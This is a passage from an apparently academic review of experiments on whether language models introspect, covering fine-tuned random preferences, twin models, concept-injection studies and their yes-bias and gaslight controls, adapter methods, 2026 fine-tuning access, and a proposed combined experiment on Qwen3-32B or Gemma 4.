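Atkinson's ablations and cross-task tests correspond roughly to the first column. They make a completely separate description unlikely in the accurate reporters, but distinguishing the second row from the third would require an intervention of the second kind. Because the report prompt shows two options, the model may compute a choice between them before it reports any weights. Researchers could overwrite that internal choice and see whether the reported weights change.

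A simpler check would be to see how much the existing reports vary. The researchers averaged 24 reports for each character, each based on different options. Suppose the model imagines a choice and then reports high weights for the attributes on which the chosen option scores higher. If the attributes vary independently, a rough calculation suggests that a single report would correlate with the five true weights at about 0.4, and the average of 24 at almost 0.9. Self-simulation could therefore explain why the averages are accurate, but the individual reports should vary with the options. A model that retrieves stored weights should instead give nearly the same numbers every time.

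#### Whether a shared item counts as self-access

The answer depends on the definition:

| Definition | Main requirement | Does a report from a shared item qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | The report is accurate, and the state helps cause it | Yes |
| Atkinson and colleagues | The report is accurate and arises from the process it describes | Yes for a preference, but not for how the model made a choice |
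| Lindsey | The report also comes from a representation of the state as the model's own | Not without further evidence |
| Song and colleagues | The report is more reliable than an outsider's method of equal or lower cost | Probably not |

The report meets the lightest definition of introspection because the stored preference is an internal state, the report describes it accurately, and changing the preference would change the report. Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared immediate cause as evidence of grounding, which is reasonable if the model is reporting what it prefers. But if the model claims to report how it weighed two particular vacuum cleaners, the stored preference is only the starting point of that weighing.

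A model could turn a stored dislike of noise into the number −60 without representing the dislike as its own, and Lindsey's definition would not count that report as introspection. Attribution similarity doesn't test whether the model represents the dislike as its own, because it compares which parts of the model matter, not what they represent.

Song's definition of introspection raises a different problem, because an outsider can learn a character's weights with less computation by asking it to make choices. Atkinson's team estimated each character's weights from 16 one-word choices, but averaged 24 longer answers to obtain the report. A single report might take little enough computation to qualify as introspection, but only if it were accurate by itself.

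A shared component counts as runtime self-access, in the broad sense used so far, if "disposition" means the stored preference. That definition is sensible for most purposes because the self-report would reflect any change to the preference, but not changes made later in the process. If a developer added a final step that blocked every risky choice, the model would behave cautiously but still call itself bold because of its stored preference for risk.

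### Why the method cannot judge a single model

Accurate reporters average 0.34 and inaccurate reporters average 0.08, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot. An accurate reporter one standard deviation below its group's average also scores 0.08.

If the scores in both groups followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of 0.20 would reject about 30% of accurate reporters and accept about 12% of inaccurate ones. If only one model in ten reported accurately, about 60% of the models above the cutoff would be inaccurate. A much higher cutoff would accept fewer inaccurate reporters but reject most of the accurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a high score as good evidence of accuracy but a low score as only weak evidence against it.

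A deeper reason for the overlap may be that accuracy and grounding are different properties, and the researchers had an independent measure only of accuracy. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a process separate from the one that drives its choices. The low score would then correctly reflect the model's grounding, even though it seems to misclassify the model. Estimation error could also produce a low score. If the report stayed accurate after the parts that drive the choices were removed, that could show the model is a correct confabulator.

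### Training a model to report what it already contains

A model may contain information about its disposition without using it in a self-report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out such information with a single adapter. They fine-tuned copies of a model to have hundreds of behaviors between them and trained the adapter to make each copy describe its own. They then applied it to models with behaviors absent from its training.

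Even an adapter reduced to one fixed vector, added at a single layer of Qwen3-14B, multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. The vector was the same for every fine-tuned model, so the information specific to each model's behavior must have come from the model itself. The adapters worked best before or around the middle of the network, which fits Atkinson's finding that reports depend on information stored fairly early. But the adapters also often made models claim behaviors that were in the adapter's training but that the models did not have. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the reports are introspective in Binder's sense.

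The reporting adapters from Kutsyk and Zieliński's July 2026 study, described earlier, link disposition and report more directly. Each adapter strengthens a behavior direction, the average difference between a model's activity on its fine-tuning prompts and on neutral prompts. A second training target keeps the model describing the behavior in English instead of acting it out, for example by replying in French.

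Across eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, this method produced at least one correct description in five attempts for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for Shenoy's method. It also reduced the share of responses that invented a behavior from 59% to 29%. Replacing the behavior direction with a random one eliminated the correct reports, so they depend on which direction is used.

The researchers see no reason why a behavior direction should influence self-reports by default. Asked a general question about itself, a model tends to give stock claims about being helpful and harmless. In one test, just adding the direction while the model answered worked less well than training the adapter. Wang's vectors worked without this training, but in that case the questions were directly about risk and the behavior was not hidden behind a trigger. So a poor self-report is weak evidence that a model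 lacks the relevant information. A good self-report after adapter training does not show that the model had access to its disposition beforehand, because the training itself makes the self-report depend on the direction.

It is also unclear how much these reports reveal about the disposition rather than the fine-tuning data. The direction comes from activity on the fine-tuning prompts, so it includes anything that distinguishes those prompts from neutral ones, such as their topic. Kutsyk and Zieliński point out that many reports went beyond the examples. A model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions said it tended to say untrue things in general. An automated judge classed 420 of its 500 responses as correct and broad in this way. But when independent raters checked a sample of such judgments across several models, they upheld only about 30%.

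A stricter control would apply the same procedure to the original model, which never learned the behavior. Researchers could use the direction from the fine-tuned model to train a reporting adapter for the original model. If the original model then described the behavior just as well, the direction would be enough to produce the report, even without the disposition.

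## Injecting concepts into activations, treated as an instrument outside training

A behavior direction taken from a fine-tuned model may carry traces of the training prompts as well as the disposition. In October 2025, Lindsey published an experiment that avoids this problem by not using fine-tuning. The experimenter adds a concept to a model's activations mid-conversation and asks whether the model notices anything.

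### How the experiment works

The first step is to build a vector for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about 100 other words removes what the requests have in common and leaves a vector for bread. The main experiments used 50 randomly selected words.

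The model then reads a short conversation in which a researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into its mind and promises to do so on half of the trials. The researcher ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations in one layer, from just before this question until the end of the answer. Control trials used the same text without the added vector.

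Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to notice a thought and name the right concept, and the claim had to come before the first mention of the concept. Without that last condition, a model could succeed by writing "bread" for no apparent reason, reading its own text and inferring that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It made no false claims in 100 control trials. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%. In some failures, the concept affected the answer but the model didn't report it. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made the answers incoherent.

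### Why an injection is a better instrument

| | Fine-tuning on random preferences | Concept injection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Good, but the model learns the preferences imperfectly | The experimenter sets the activations directly |
| Independence | Random target weights | Random choice of trials and concepts |
| Main threat to exclusion | Training may also store a description | The vector may make certain answers more likely |

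Fine-tuning can teach a model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the model can then recall that fact whenever someone asks. A model may also have read about concept injection during training, but it can't learn from its training text or the prompt which trials contain an injection. If its answers differ between trials with and without an injection, the cause must be something that happened inside the network during the conversation.

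In the notation used earlier, let Z be the injection, X the presence of a foreign pattern in the activations, and R the claim to notice one. The injection determines X completely, so π is 1 and the Wald ratio is just a difference between two rates:

β + γ/π = β + γ = 0.20 − 0 = 0.20

Here β is the effect of the model registering the pattern, and γ is any other effect of the vector on the answer. (The figure of 0.20 slightly understates the model's performance, because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model also named the concept.) Because relevance is perfect, X and Z never differ, so comparing injection trials with control trials cannot separate β from γ. Separating them requires other questions or other kinds of trial.

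Causal bypassing is a much greater risk for the part of the answer that names the concept than for the part that reports an injection. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model could name the concept correctly without having detected anything. It is less obvious why the same vector should make the model report that a thought was injected. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Morris and Plunkett consider the report of an injection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

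The vector might still just make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is an easy way to bring it up. Lindsey tried a version of the prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. A more serious possibility is that injection makes a model say "yes" to anything.

### Does injection just make "yes" more likely?

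Lindsey checked this with what amounts to a negative-control outcome. With the same vectors injected, the model answered 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It did not say yes more often than usual.

Later researchers looked at the probabilities behind the answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the two kinds of question in Llama-3.1-8B and concludes that a general shift toward "yes" explains the entire effect in that model. The online analysis *Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models. On average, injection raised the log odds of "yes" by the same amount for the detection question as for questions like "Is the Earth flat?" In individual models, the change for the detection question ranged from 4.14 higher to 2.83 lower than the change for the other questions.

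The analysis proposes that injection makes models less certain, which moves the odds of any confident answer toward even. It tested this by also including questions whose correct answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injection pushed these answers toward "no", which a simple bias toward "yes" could not explain. The results were less clear for the reversed detection question, which asked whether the trial was a control. Injection made Qwen-14B more likely to say that it was.

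If this explanation is right, the choice of scale can create an effect in either direction. Suppose that injection halves the log odds of every answer and does nothing else. The starting values here are invented:

| | Log odds of "yes", before and after | Chance of "yes", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | −8, then −4 | 0.03%, then 1.8% |
| Detection question | −2, then −1 | 12%, then 27% |

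The share of "yes" answers rises by 15 percentage points on the detection question and by less than 2 on the factual question, which looks like evidence of self-access. But the log odds of "yes" move four times as far on the factual question, which looks like evidence against it. A fair control question would need to start with the same confidence in "no" as the detection question, because the bias must affect both outcomes equally. Questions about obvious facts about the Earth are unlikely to meet this requirement.

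Lost certainty can pull a confident "no" toward even odds but not past them, so it can't explain a model that says "yes" more than half the time. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected some concepts far more often than that. It reported noticing the vector for "trees" on 97% of trials and the one for "monuments" on none.

The same researchers tested whether the detectable vectors simply point toward "yes". If they did, reversing one should stop the detection. They took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. A bias toward "yes" is therefore not the whole explanation in Gemma, though it may well contribute to the effect in some models.

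### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4% to 54% of trials but named the right concept on only 1% to 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% for reporting an injection and 13% for naming the concept. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

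Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20% because they include only coherent answers. Injection makes many answers incoherent, so excluding those answers selects trials after the exposure, here the injection, has had its effect. Lederman and Mahowald also dropped injection strengths at which detection never reached 25%.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the injected concept was. When the researchers asked Qwen to name a word without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then name a default word.

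Three further experiments separated noticing from naming:

- The researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, so that it said "Bread" where it would have said "Ok". In one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 points in any layer.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but in the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
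- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the vector needed time to overcome the default.

The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* supports the same conclusion. It injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades", while asking models whether they detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models answered yes significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

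Most of these experiments kept the vector active while the model was answering. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the question, so the model had to rely on stored activations from the earlier text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that their Qwen model detected only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work. One of the researchers argued in a comment on the online analysis that if the model names the concept correctly under these conditions, it must have access to its earlier state. Lederman and Mahowald are not convinced, because a concept could persist in the stored activations and make its own name more likely without the model recognizing it.

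Their term "content-agnostic" also needs some qualification, because detection depends on which direction the experimenter injects, as the gap between "trees" and "monuments" shows. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed them on only 9 of 100 trials. The content affects whether a model notices an injection, but a model that notices one doesn't reliably identify what was injected.

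The control questions show how much the result depends on the setting. In many layers, Qwen was as likely after an injection to answer that another model had received one as to answer that it had itself. Even in the better layers, at one setting, it answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered that it had received an injection more often than it gave any of these answers, so some effect remains after the controls, but only in some layers.

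### Pushing the concept through the prompt

Singh and colleagues, whose simple classifiers performed as well as models on other introspection tasks, raised a different objection to Lindsey's design. The statements "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that can detect only that something is unusual will also appear to detect that someone altered its activations.

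They separated the two with a third kind of trial, called the "gaslight" condition. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but nobody changes the activations directly. This is a negative-control exposure, like the father's antidepressants in the pregnancy study. It shares the suspected source of error, an odd preoccupation with a concept, but lacks the injection that is supposed to cause the report. If models reported only actual injections, they would report none here.

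Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false claims on ordinary control trials. They also frequently described the gaslight trials as injections.

The control is open to question, because every prompt changes a model's activations. A model that has a strange preoccupation and can answer only "injected" or "nothing" might reasonably pick "injected". Singh's team therefore added a third answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model. Llama performed close to chance and tended to label everything an injection. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

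These models evidently can't tell where an unusual state came from, but they may still have access to the state. The text is identical on injection and control trials, so even a general sensitivity to irregularity must be a response to something inside the network. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could register what is in its states without knowing their origin. They mainly dispute the stronger claim that models represent their own states *as* states. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would also be accurate, but nobody would say that the rule monitors itself.

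*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is mostly about how to define introspection. In the broad sense of runtime self-access, a report that something is unusual qualifies if it depends on the model's state at the time, but it is much less informative than a report of what that state is.

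### What happens between the injection and the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the process in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. Gemma answers no to the detection question by default, and a group of components in its later layers, which the researchers call gates, promotes that answer. Soon after the injection, very many other components respond, each to its own range of directions. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

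Interventions support this account. When the researchers left the injection in place but restored the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection made the model claim an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Restoring the gates had a smaller effect on naming. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim of detection, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time before they restored the gates and 46.2% after. Noticing and naming therefore rely on largely separate parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behavior alone. Removing the components that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference, which is further evidence against a simple yes-bias.

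The default "no" comes from training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often on control trials (42.3%) as on injection trials. In the open model OLMo, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns to favor one of two answers to the same request. No single subject in the training data was necessary for this ability. The same training also seems to suppress some of it. Removing the direction that produces refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a learned tendency to avoid claiming thoughts.

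*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replaces the yes-or-no question with a harder one. The model sees ten labeled words, the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to pick a label or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the model's first output probabilities, so they need no grader. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Three smaller models averaged between 44% and 66%, though only on concepts the researchers had selected as easy to locate. LLaMA-3.1-8B was also prone to false alarms, picking a position on 87% of the trials without an injection when the digits were in shuffled order.

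The researchers found two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other influences which position it gives. When they combined the first group's output from an injection at one word with the second group's output from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position of the second word. In the earlier Gemma study, individual attention heads had little effect. The results may be compatible, because locating a change requires carrying information between words, and a yes-or-no answer may require less.

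An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can report its position without any general ability to inspect itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using a model's activations near the answer. Early in OLMo's pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2%, compared with 11.1% for chance. The model's score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin's team moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh.

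### A null result with sham interventions

Not every attempt has found an effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes tests on eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Each intervention had a matching sham, a run in which the researcher asked the same questions but altered nothing. Across 11,216 such pairs from two of the models, using the reports to tell interventions from shams gave a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Any advantage over guessing is very unlikely to exceed 0.0015, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

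The interventions were also strong enough to detect. A linear classifier recognized them from the same activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. As a positive control, the researcher fine-tuned a copy of the first model to report such interventions, and the copy was right on all 200 test trials.

The result conflicts less with Lindsey's than it seems to, because the interventions did not add a recognizable concept and the models were much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B, which supplied about two-thirds of the pairs, said that nothing had changed on essentially every trial. Its stated confidence in that answer was lower after real interventions, by enough to distinguish them from shams with a score of 0.647, so some information about the interventions did reach the output. A strong default "no", like the one in Gemma, could produce this pattern.

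### Passing states and lasting dispositions

The best evidence from injection experiments suggests that some models, at some settings, give reports that depend on their internal state at the time. Neither stored descriptions nor a general bias toward answering yes can fully account for these reports. But an instrumental variable estimate applies only to the exposures that the instrument changes. An injection creates a state that lasts for part of one conversation, so the estimate doesn't cover the dispositions that fine-tuning creates, which are present in every conversation.

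The result may not carry over to fine-tuned traits. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections by comparing their activations with those expected from the context. An injected concept such as bread stands out in a conversation about neural networks. But a fine-tuned preference for risk is part of the model's normal processing, since Wang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning added roughly the same direction at nearly every word. A mechanism that detects departures from normal would probably miss it.

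Lindsey's other experiments also suggest several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability. In one, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if Lindsey had injected the same concept into its activations before the reply. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect, so the model seems to have used its earlier state to answer. The injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, and did not work at the layer that was best for noticing injected thoughts.

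If two questions about a single word depend on different layers, a question about risk preferences may depend on something else. Lederman and Mahowald express the same reservation about self-knowledge of preferences. A model could draw on its actual risk preferences when describing itself even if it failed every injection test, and it could describe them from a stored fact even if it noticed every injection.

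## Combining the designs, and which are feasible with current models

A model could pass the injection test and fail every test of its preferences, or the reverse, and both results could be accurate. Researchers therefore need to know what each design measures and how it could go wrong before they treat results from different designs as supporting one another.

| Design | What researchers vary | Main assumption | Likely error if it fails | Access needed | Has anyone run it? |
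|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random preferences | The tastes behind the training choices | The choices affect reports only through the disposition | Toward self-access | Fine-tuning service | Yes, though the match between reports and targets appears only as plotted curves |
| Twin model | Whose behavior they compare with the report | The twin shares the first model's data, priors and stored descriptions | Toward self-access | Fine-tuning service | Suitable models exist, but nobody has published the comparison |
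| Control question | Whether the disposition is active, or whom the question is about | The code word does not control a stored description | Toward self-access | Fine-tuning service | Only in parts |
| Fixed report training | Behavior, while the report examples stay the same | The data that change behavior do not directly change reports | Toward self-access | Control of the training objective | Yes for single answers, with unclear results for dispositions |
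| Shared components | Which parts of an adapter are active | No part holds both the disposition and a separate description | Toward self-access | Open weights | Yes, mainly in one model |
| Concept injection | Activations during a conversation | The vector affects the report only through the state | Toward self-access | Open weights | Yes, for passing states |

### Most of the errors favor self-access

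The fourth column is a problem for triangulation, which works best when some methods err in opposite directions. The first four designs also share a possible source of error, a description that training left in the weights, separate from the disposition itself. This description would make reports match the random preferences. If it included accidents of one training run, it would also give the model a false advantage over a twin. If the code word retrieved the description, it would seem to switch on and off with the disposition, and if the later data rewrote it, it would seem to follow current behavior.

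Agreement between designs adds little evidence if they share a source of error. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 50% chance of having self-access, and each design gives a positive result 90% of the time if it does and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Three positive results raise the probability of self-access to 92% if the designs err independently. If the designs always give the same result, the second and third add nothing, and the probability is 69%.

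Some errors bias results against finding self-access. Noise in the estimated weights can make a live report look like a stored one. A question about another assistant can hide self-access if the model bases its answer on itself, and a trained habit of denying inner states can hide it in injection experiments. The training labels in the experiments by Guo and colleagues also worked against finding self-access, because they rewarded the outdated explanation wherever the old and new behavior differed. The models still usually favored explanations that fit their current behavior. This is stronger evidence of self-access than a match the training had encouraged, although it concerns single answers, not dispositions.

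For the same reason, a null result is more convincing when the design is biased toward finding self-access. Karvonen's team compared models from different companies, whose different priors should have helped each model predict itself, but found no self-prediction advantage. This is evidence against self-access for the long responses they studied, though self-simulation would have been difficult for those anyway.

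Epidemiologists sometimes use two comparisons that are biased in opposite directions. Lawlor and colleagues describe comparing people who have bowel cancer with two control groups. Patients may over-report habits they suspect of causing their illness, so comparing them with the general population can exaggerate the risk. People with other cancers are more likely to over-report in the same way, but the habit may have caused some of their cancers too, which makes the risk look smaller. Researchers could similarly compare a model with two twins. One would come from a different model family and share too few of the model's priors, and the other would be a nearly identical copy that shares too much of its behavior. If the model had no advantage even over the distant twin, that would count strongly against self-access. An advantage over the close twin would be good evidence that the report contains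 something specific to that model, though this could still be an accident of training that the model has stored.

### Three different questions

Triangulation also requires the methods to address the same question. Guo and colleagues divide recent research into studies of whether models notice outside tampering and studies, including their own, of whether they can model their own outputs. Describing a lasting disposition is another task. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models to predict properties of their next response barely improved how well they described their general tendencies.

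| Question | Designs that have tested it |
|---|---|
| Does the model notice a passing state? | Concept injection |
| Can it predict or explain one answer? | Fixed report training, and the tests of self-prediction with a second model |
| Can it describe a lasting disposition? | Random preferences, control questions, shared components |

A positive result in one row is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, the concept-injection results cannot substitute for the missing twin comparison on preferences.

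The exposures also differ in timing, since an injection is brief and a fine-tuned preference is permanent. Lawlor and colleagues give a medical example of how timing can matter. Researchers suggested that the effect of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease might depend on when women took it relative to menopause, but only after the results of trials had come out.

One experiment could combine these designs. Wang's steering vectors for risk produce the same kind of disposition as fine-tuning, but an experimenter can add them for just a few sentences. Researchers could then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and how it feels about risk. If it described its attitude differently but denied noticing anything, detecting a state and describing a disposition would be separate abilities, even when the same intervention causes both the state and the disposition. Researchers would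 still need to ask about other people's attitudes as a control.

### Whether counterfactual questions have answers

Some tests use questions about a state the model isn't in. Such a question might have no definite answer, and then neither explanation of the report could be right. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that a counterfactual question is well-posed only if the intervention it names determines the answer, whatever else is in the prompt.

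The researchers made steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models. They steered each model toward an emotion and recorded its answers to 20 versions of the question "How do you feel right now?" They then turned the steering off and asked the model to predict the exact answer it would give if steered toward an emotion such as joy. Some prompts included four answers the model had given when steered toward another emotion, such as anger.

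The score is the prediction's word overlap with the answer under the wrong emotion, minus its word overlap with the answer under the right one. A positive score means the prediction overlapped more with the answer under the wrong emotion.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion, unlabeled | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.114 |
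| Examples correctly labeled, in a stricter format | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.010 |
| Examples falsely labeled, in the same format | −0.010 | 0.094 | 0.041 |

Unlabeled examples shifted all three models toward the wrong emotion. The scores for Qwen and Gemma rose to about 0.11 with eight examples instead of four. Correct labels removed the shift, and false labels brought it back in Gemma and Llama.

This shows that the models' predictions depend on the prompt, but not that the questions lack answers. The researchers had steered the models and recorded their outputs. The models always produced their most probable next word, so each combination of emotion and question had exactly one answer.

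The models couldn't predict those answers. Even without misleading examples, their predictions covered only 1% to 3% of the distance from zero to a perfect score, which was between −0.75 and −0.96 depending on the model. When a model can barely predict the answer, following the examples is reasonable, especially when nothing in the prompt indicates that they come from a different emotion. The labels also came with explicit instructions to ignore the examples or to use them, so part of the labels' effect may come from the models following those instructions. Finally, the scoring discarded common words for emotions, so a model that correctly predicted a happier answer could get no credit.

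The experiment does not test live introspection either. The model made its prediction while unsteered, so the prediction could not depend on the steered state. At best, the model could have simulated what steering would do to it.

The objection does apply to questions that leave the intervention vague. The prompts named an emotion but not the layer or strength of the steering, and different settings could produce different answers. The usual test of self-access is whether a report would change if the disposition were gone, but the result may depend on whether researchers remove it by retraining the model, leaving out a code word or deleting part of an adapter. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the intervention, carrying it out and limiting their conclusion to it. Guo's questions already meet this standard, because deleting a hint is an exact change to the prompt and the researchers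 recorded the answer with and without the hint.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* also suggests, as a check, holding the intervention fixed and changing only the examples in the prompt. If adding an example of another character's tastes substantially changes a model's report about Macbeth, the report's accuracy without that example is weaker evidence of introspection.

### What researchers can run in late 2026

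| Access | Designs available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Questions about self and others, compared with behavior | Researchers can change a disposition only through text that the model can read |
| Standard fine-tuning service | Random preferences, twin models, code words | Researchers cannot inspect activations, and the provider can withdraw the model |
| Custom training with downloadable adapters | All six, if researchers can run the open model themselves | Training may be limited to adapters |
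| Open weights and suitable hardware | All six | Pretraining has already fixed the priors |
| The whole training run | All six, with control over priors | Cost |

With only chat access, researchers can measure how accurate a model's self-reports are, but they can't find out where an accurate report comes from. For example, a researcher can make a chatbot cautious by telling it to be cautious, but if it then calls itself cautious, it may just be repeating the instruction.

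Fine-tuning removes that problem, but proprietary models are becoming harder to fine-tune. Plunkett's, Binder's and Vaugrante's teams all relied on OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used the service lost access to training on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training runs only until January 6, 2027. They can keep using models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base models, so a team that still has its fine-tuned models could ask them new questions. Vaugrante's team can no longer do this with the smallest model in its study, GPT-4.1 nano, because OpenAI shut down fine-tuned versions of it in October.

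Some customers can also fine-tune models through Microsoft's Foundry service. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing Foundry users (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft's list of models that can be fine-tuned on Foundry also includes GPT-4.1-mini and open models such as Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. These models are useful for repeating earlier experiments, but they are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

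Open models now offer more choice. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists four versions of Gemma 4, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab reports in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that, as of October, its training service Tinker covered models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. The company's own open model, described in *Inkling* (2026), has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time.

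Tinker suits most of these designs. Researchers write the training objective themselves and can download the trained weights (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker* documentation), so they could switch off parts of an adapter on their own hardware. But Tinker trains only adapters, and in Guo's experiments explanations did not favor current behavior when the adapters were small. A null result from fixed report training on Tinker could therefore be due to the adapter's size.

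Model size also limits which designs are feasible. When Atkinson and colleagues trained models on choices alone, only the largest Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion) models they tested learned to report their new preferences accurately. Training only the early layers helped a smaller model, but this requires control over which layers are trained. Training directly on reports also helps, but makes it harder to tell what the model could do beforehand.

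A university group can work with models of about 30 billion parameters. Experiments on smaller ones can take very little compute. For example, all those in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* took less than nine hours on a single graphics processor.

Researchers could handle shared priors best by controlling the whole training run. They could pretrain two models on the same text except for passages about AI assistants, give both the same random preferences, and see whether their reports differ. They could also train twins that differ from the start, as the OLMo versions in Song's study did. No published experiment on instilled preferences has controlled the whole training run, and for random preferences it may not be worth the expense, since priors carry little information about preferences chosen at random.

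### One experiment on an open model

Applying several designs to one model would be more informative than spreading them over different models and tasks. For example, according to Treur and colleagues, the study that compared mothers' antidepressant use with fathers' also compared siblings whose exposure differed, and looked separately at mothers who had taken the drugs before pregnancy but not during it. A twin model is roughly comparable to the father, and a disposition that is switched off resembles a drug the mother has stopped taking.

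The following proposal uses Qwen3-32B or Gemma 4 31B, because both can learn to report preferences from choices alone:

1. **Random preferences.** Researchers draw weights for 100 characters with five attributes each, giving 500 random weights.
2. **A switch.** In half of the training examples, a code word comes first and the correct choice follows the random weights. In the other half, there is no code word and the correct choice is whatever the original model would have picked.
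3. **Twins.** They train five copies on the same examples, varying only the random seed. They then measure choices and reports in separate conversations, with and without the code word.
4. **Later training on behavior.** They draw new weights for every character and train the copies on choices that follow them, again after the code word. Meanwhile, they keep training each copy to repeat its earlier reports for 50 of the characters. The other 50 provide the test.

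The training set would have to be large. Atkinson's team used 32 examples per training step, and their model reported well at step 3,000, after seeing about 96,000 choices. That is 960 choices per character, compared with 50 in Plunkett's experiment. Adding the examples without a code word would double the total.

One more copy of the model would test the weakest assumption, that the code word does not control memory. Researchers would train this copy so that, after the code word, its choices follow one set of random weights and its reports state a second, unrelated set. Its reports would come from stored descriptions by design, so if they faded when researchers left out the code word, the code word would be controlling memory. A similar fade in the other copies would then be weak evidence of live introspection.

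#### Predicted results

The predictions below use the invented values from earlier sections, in which the training weights correlate with the choices at 0.8 and with the reports at 0.5. They assume that the twins differ from the training weights in unrelated ways, that the code word controls only the disposition, and that the later choices do not change stored descriptions.

| Correlation of reports with | Learned self-description | Runtime self-access | Half of each |
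|---|---|---|---|
| Training weights, code word present | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
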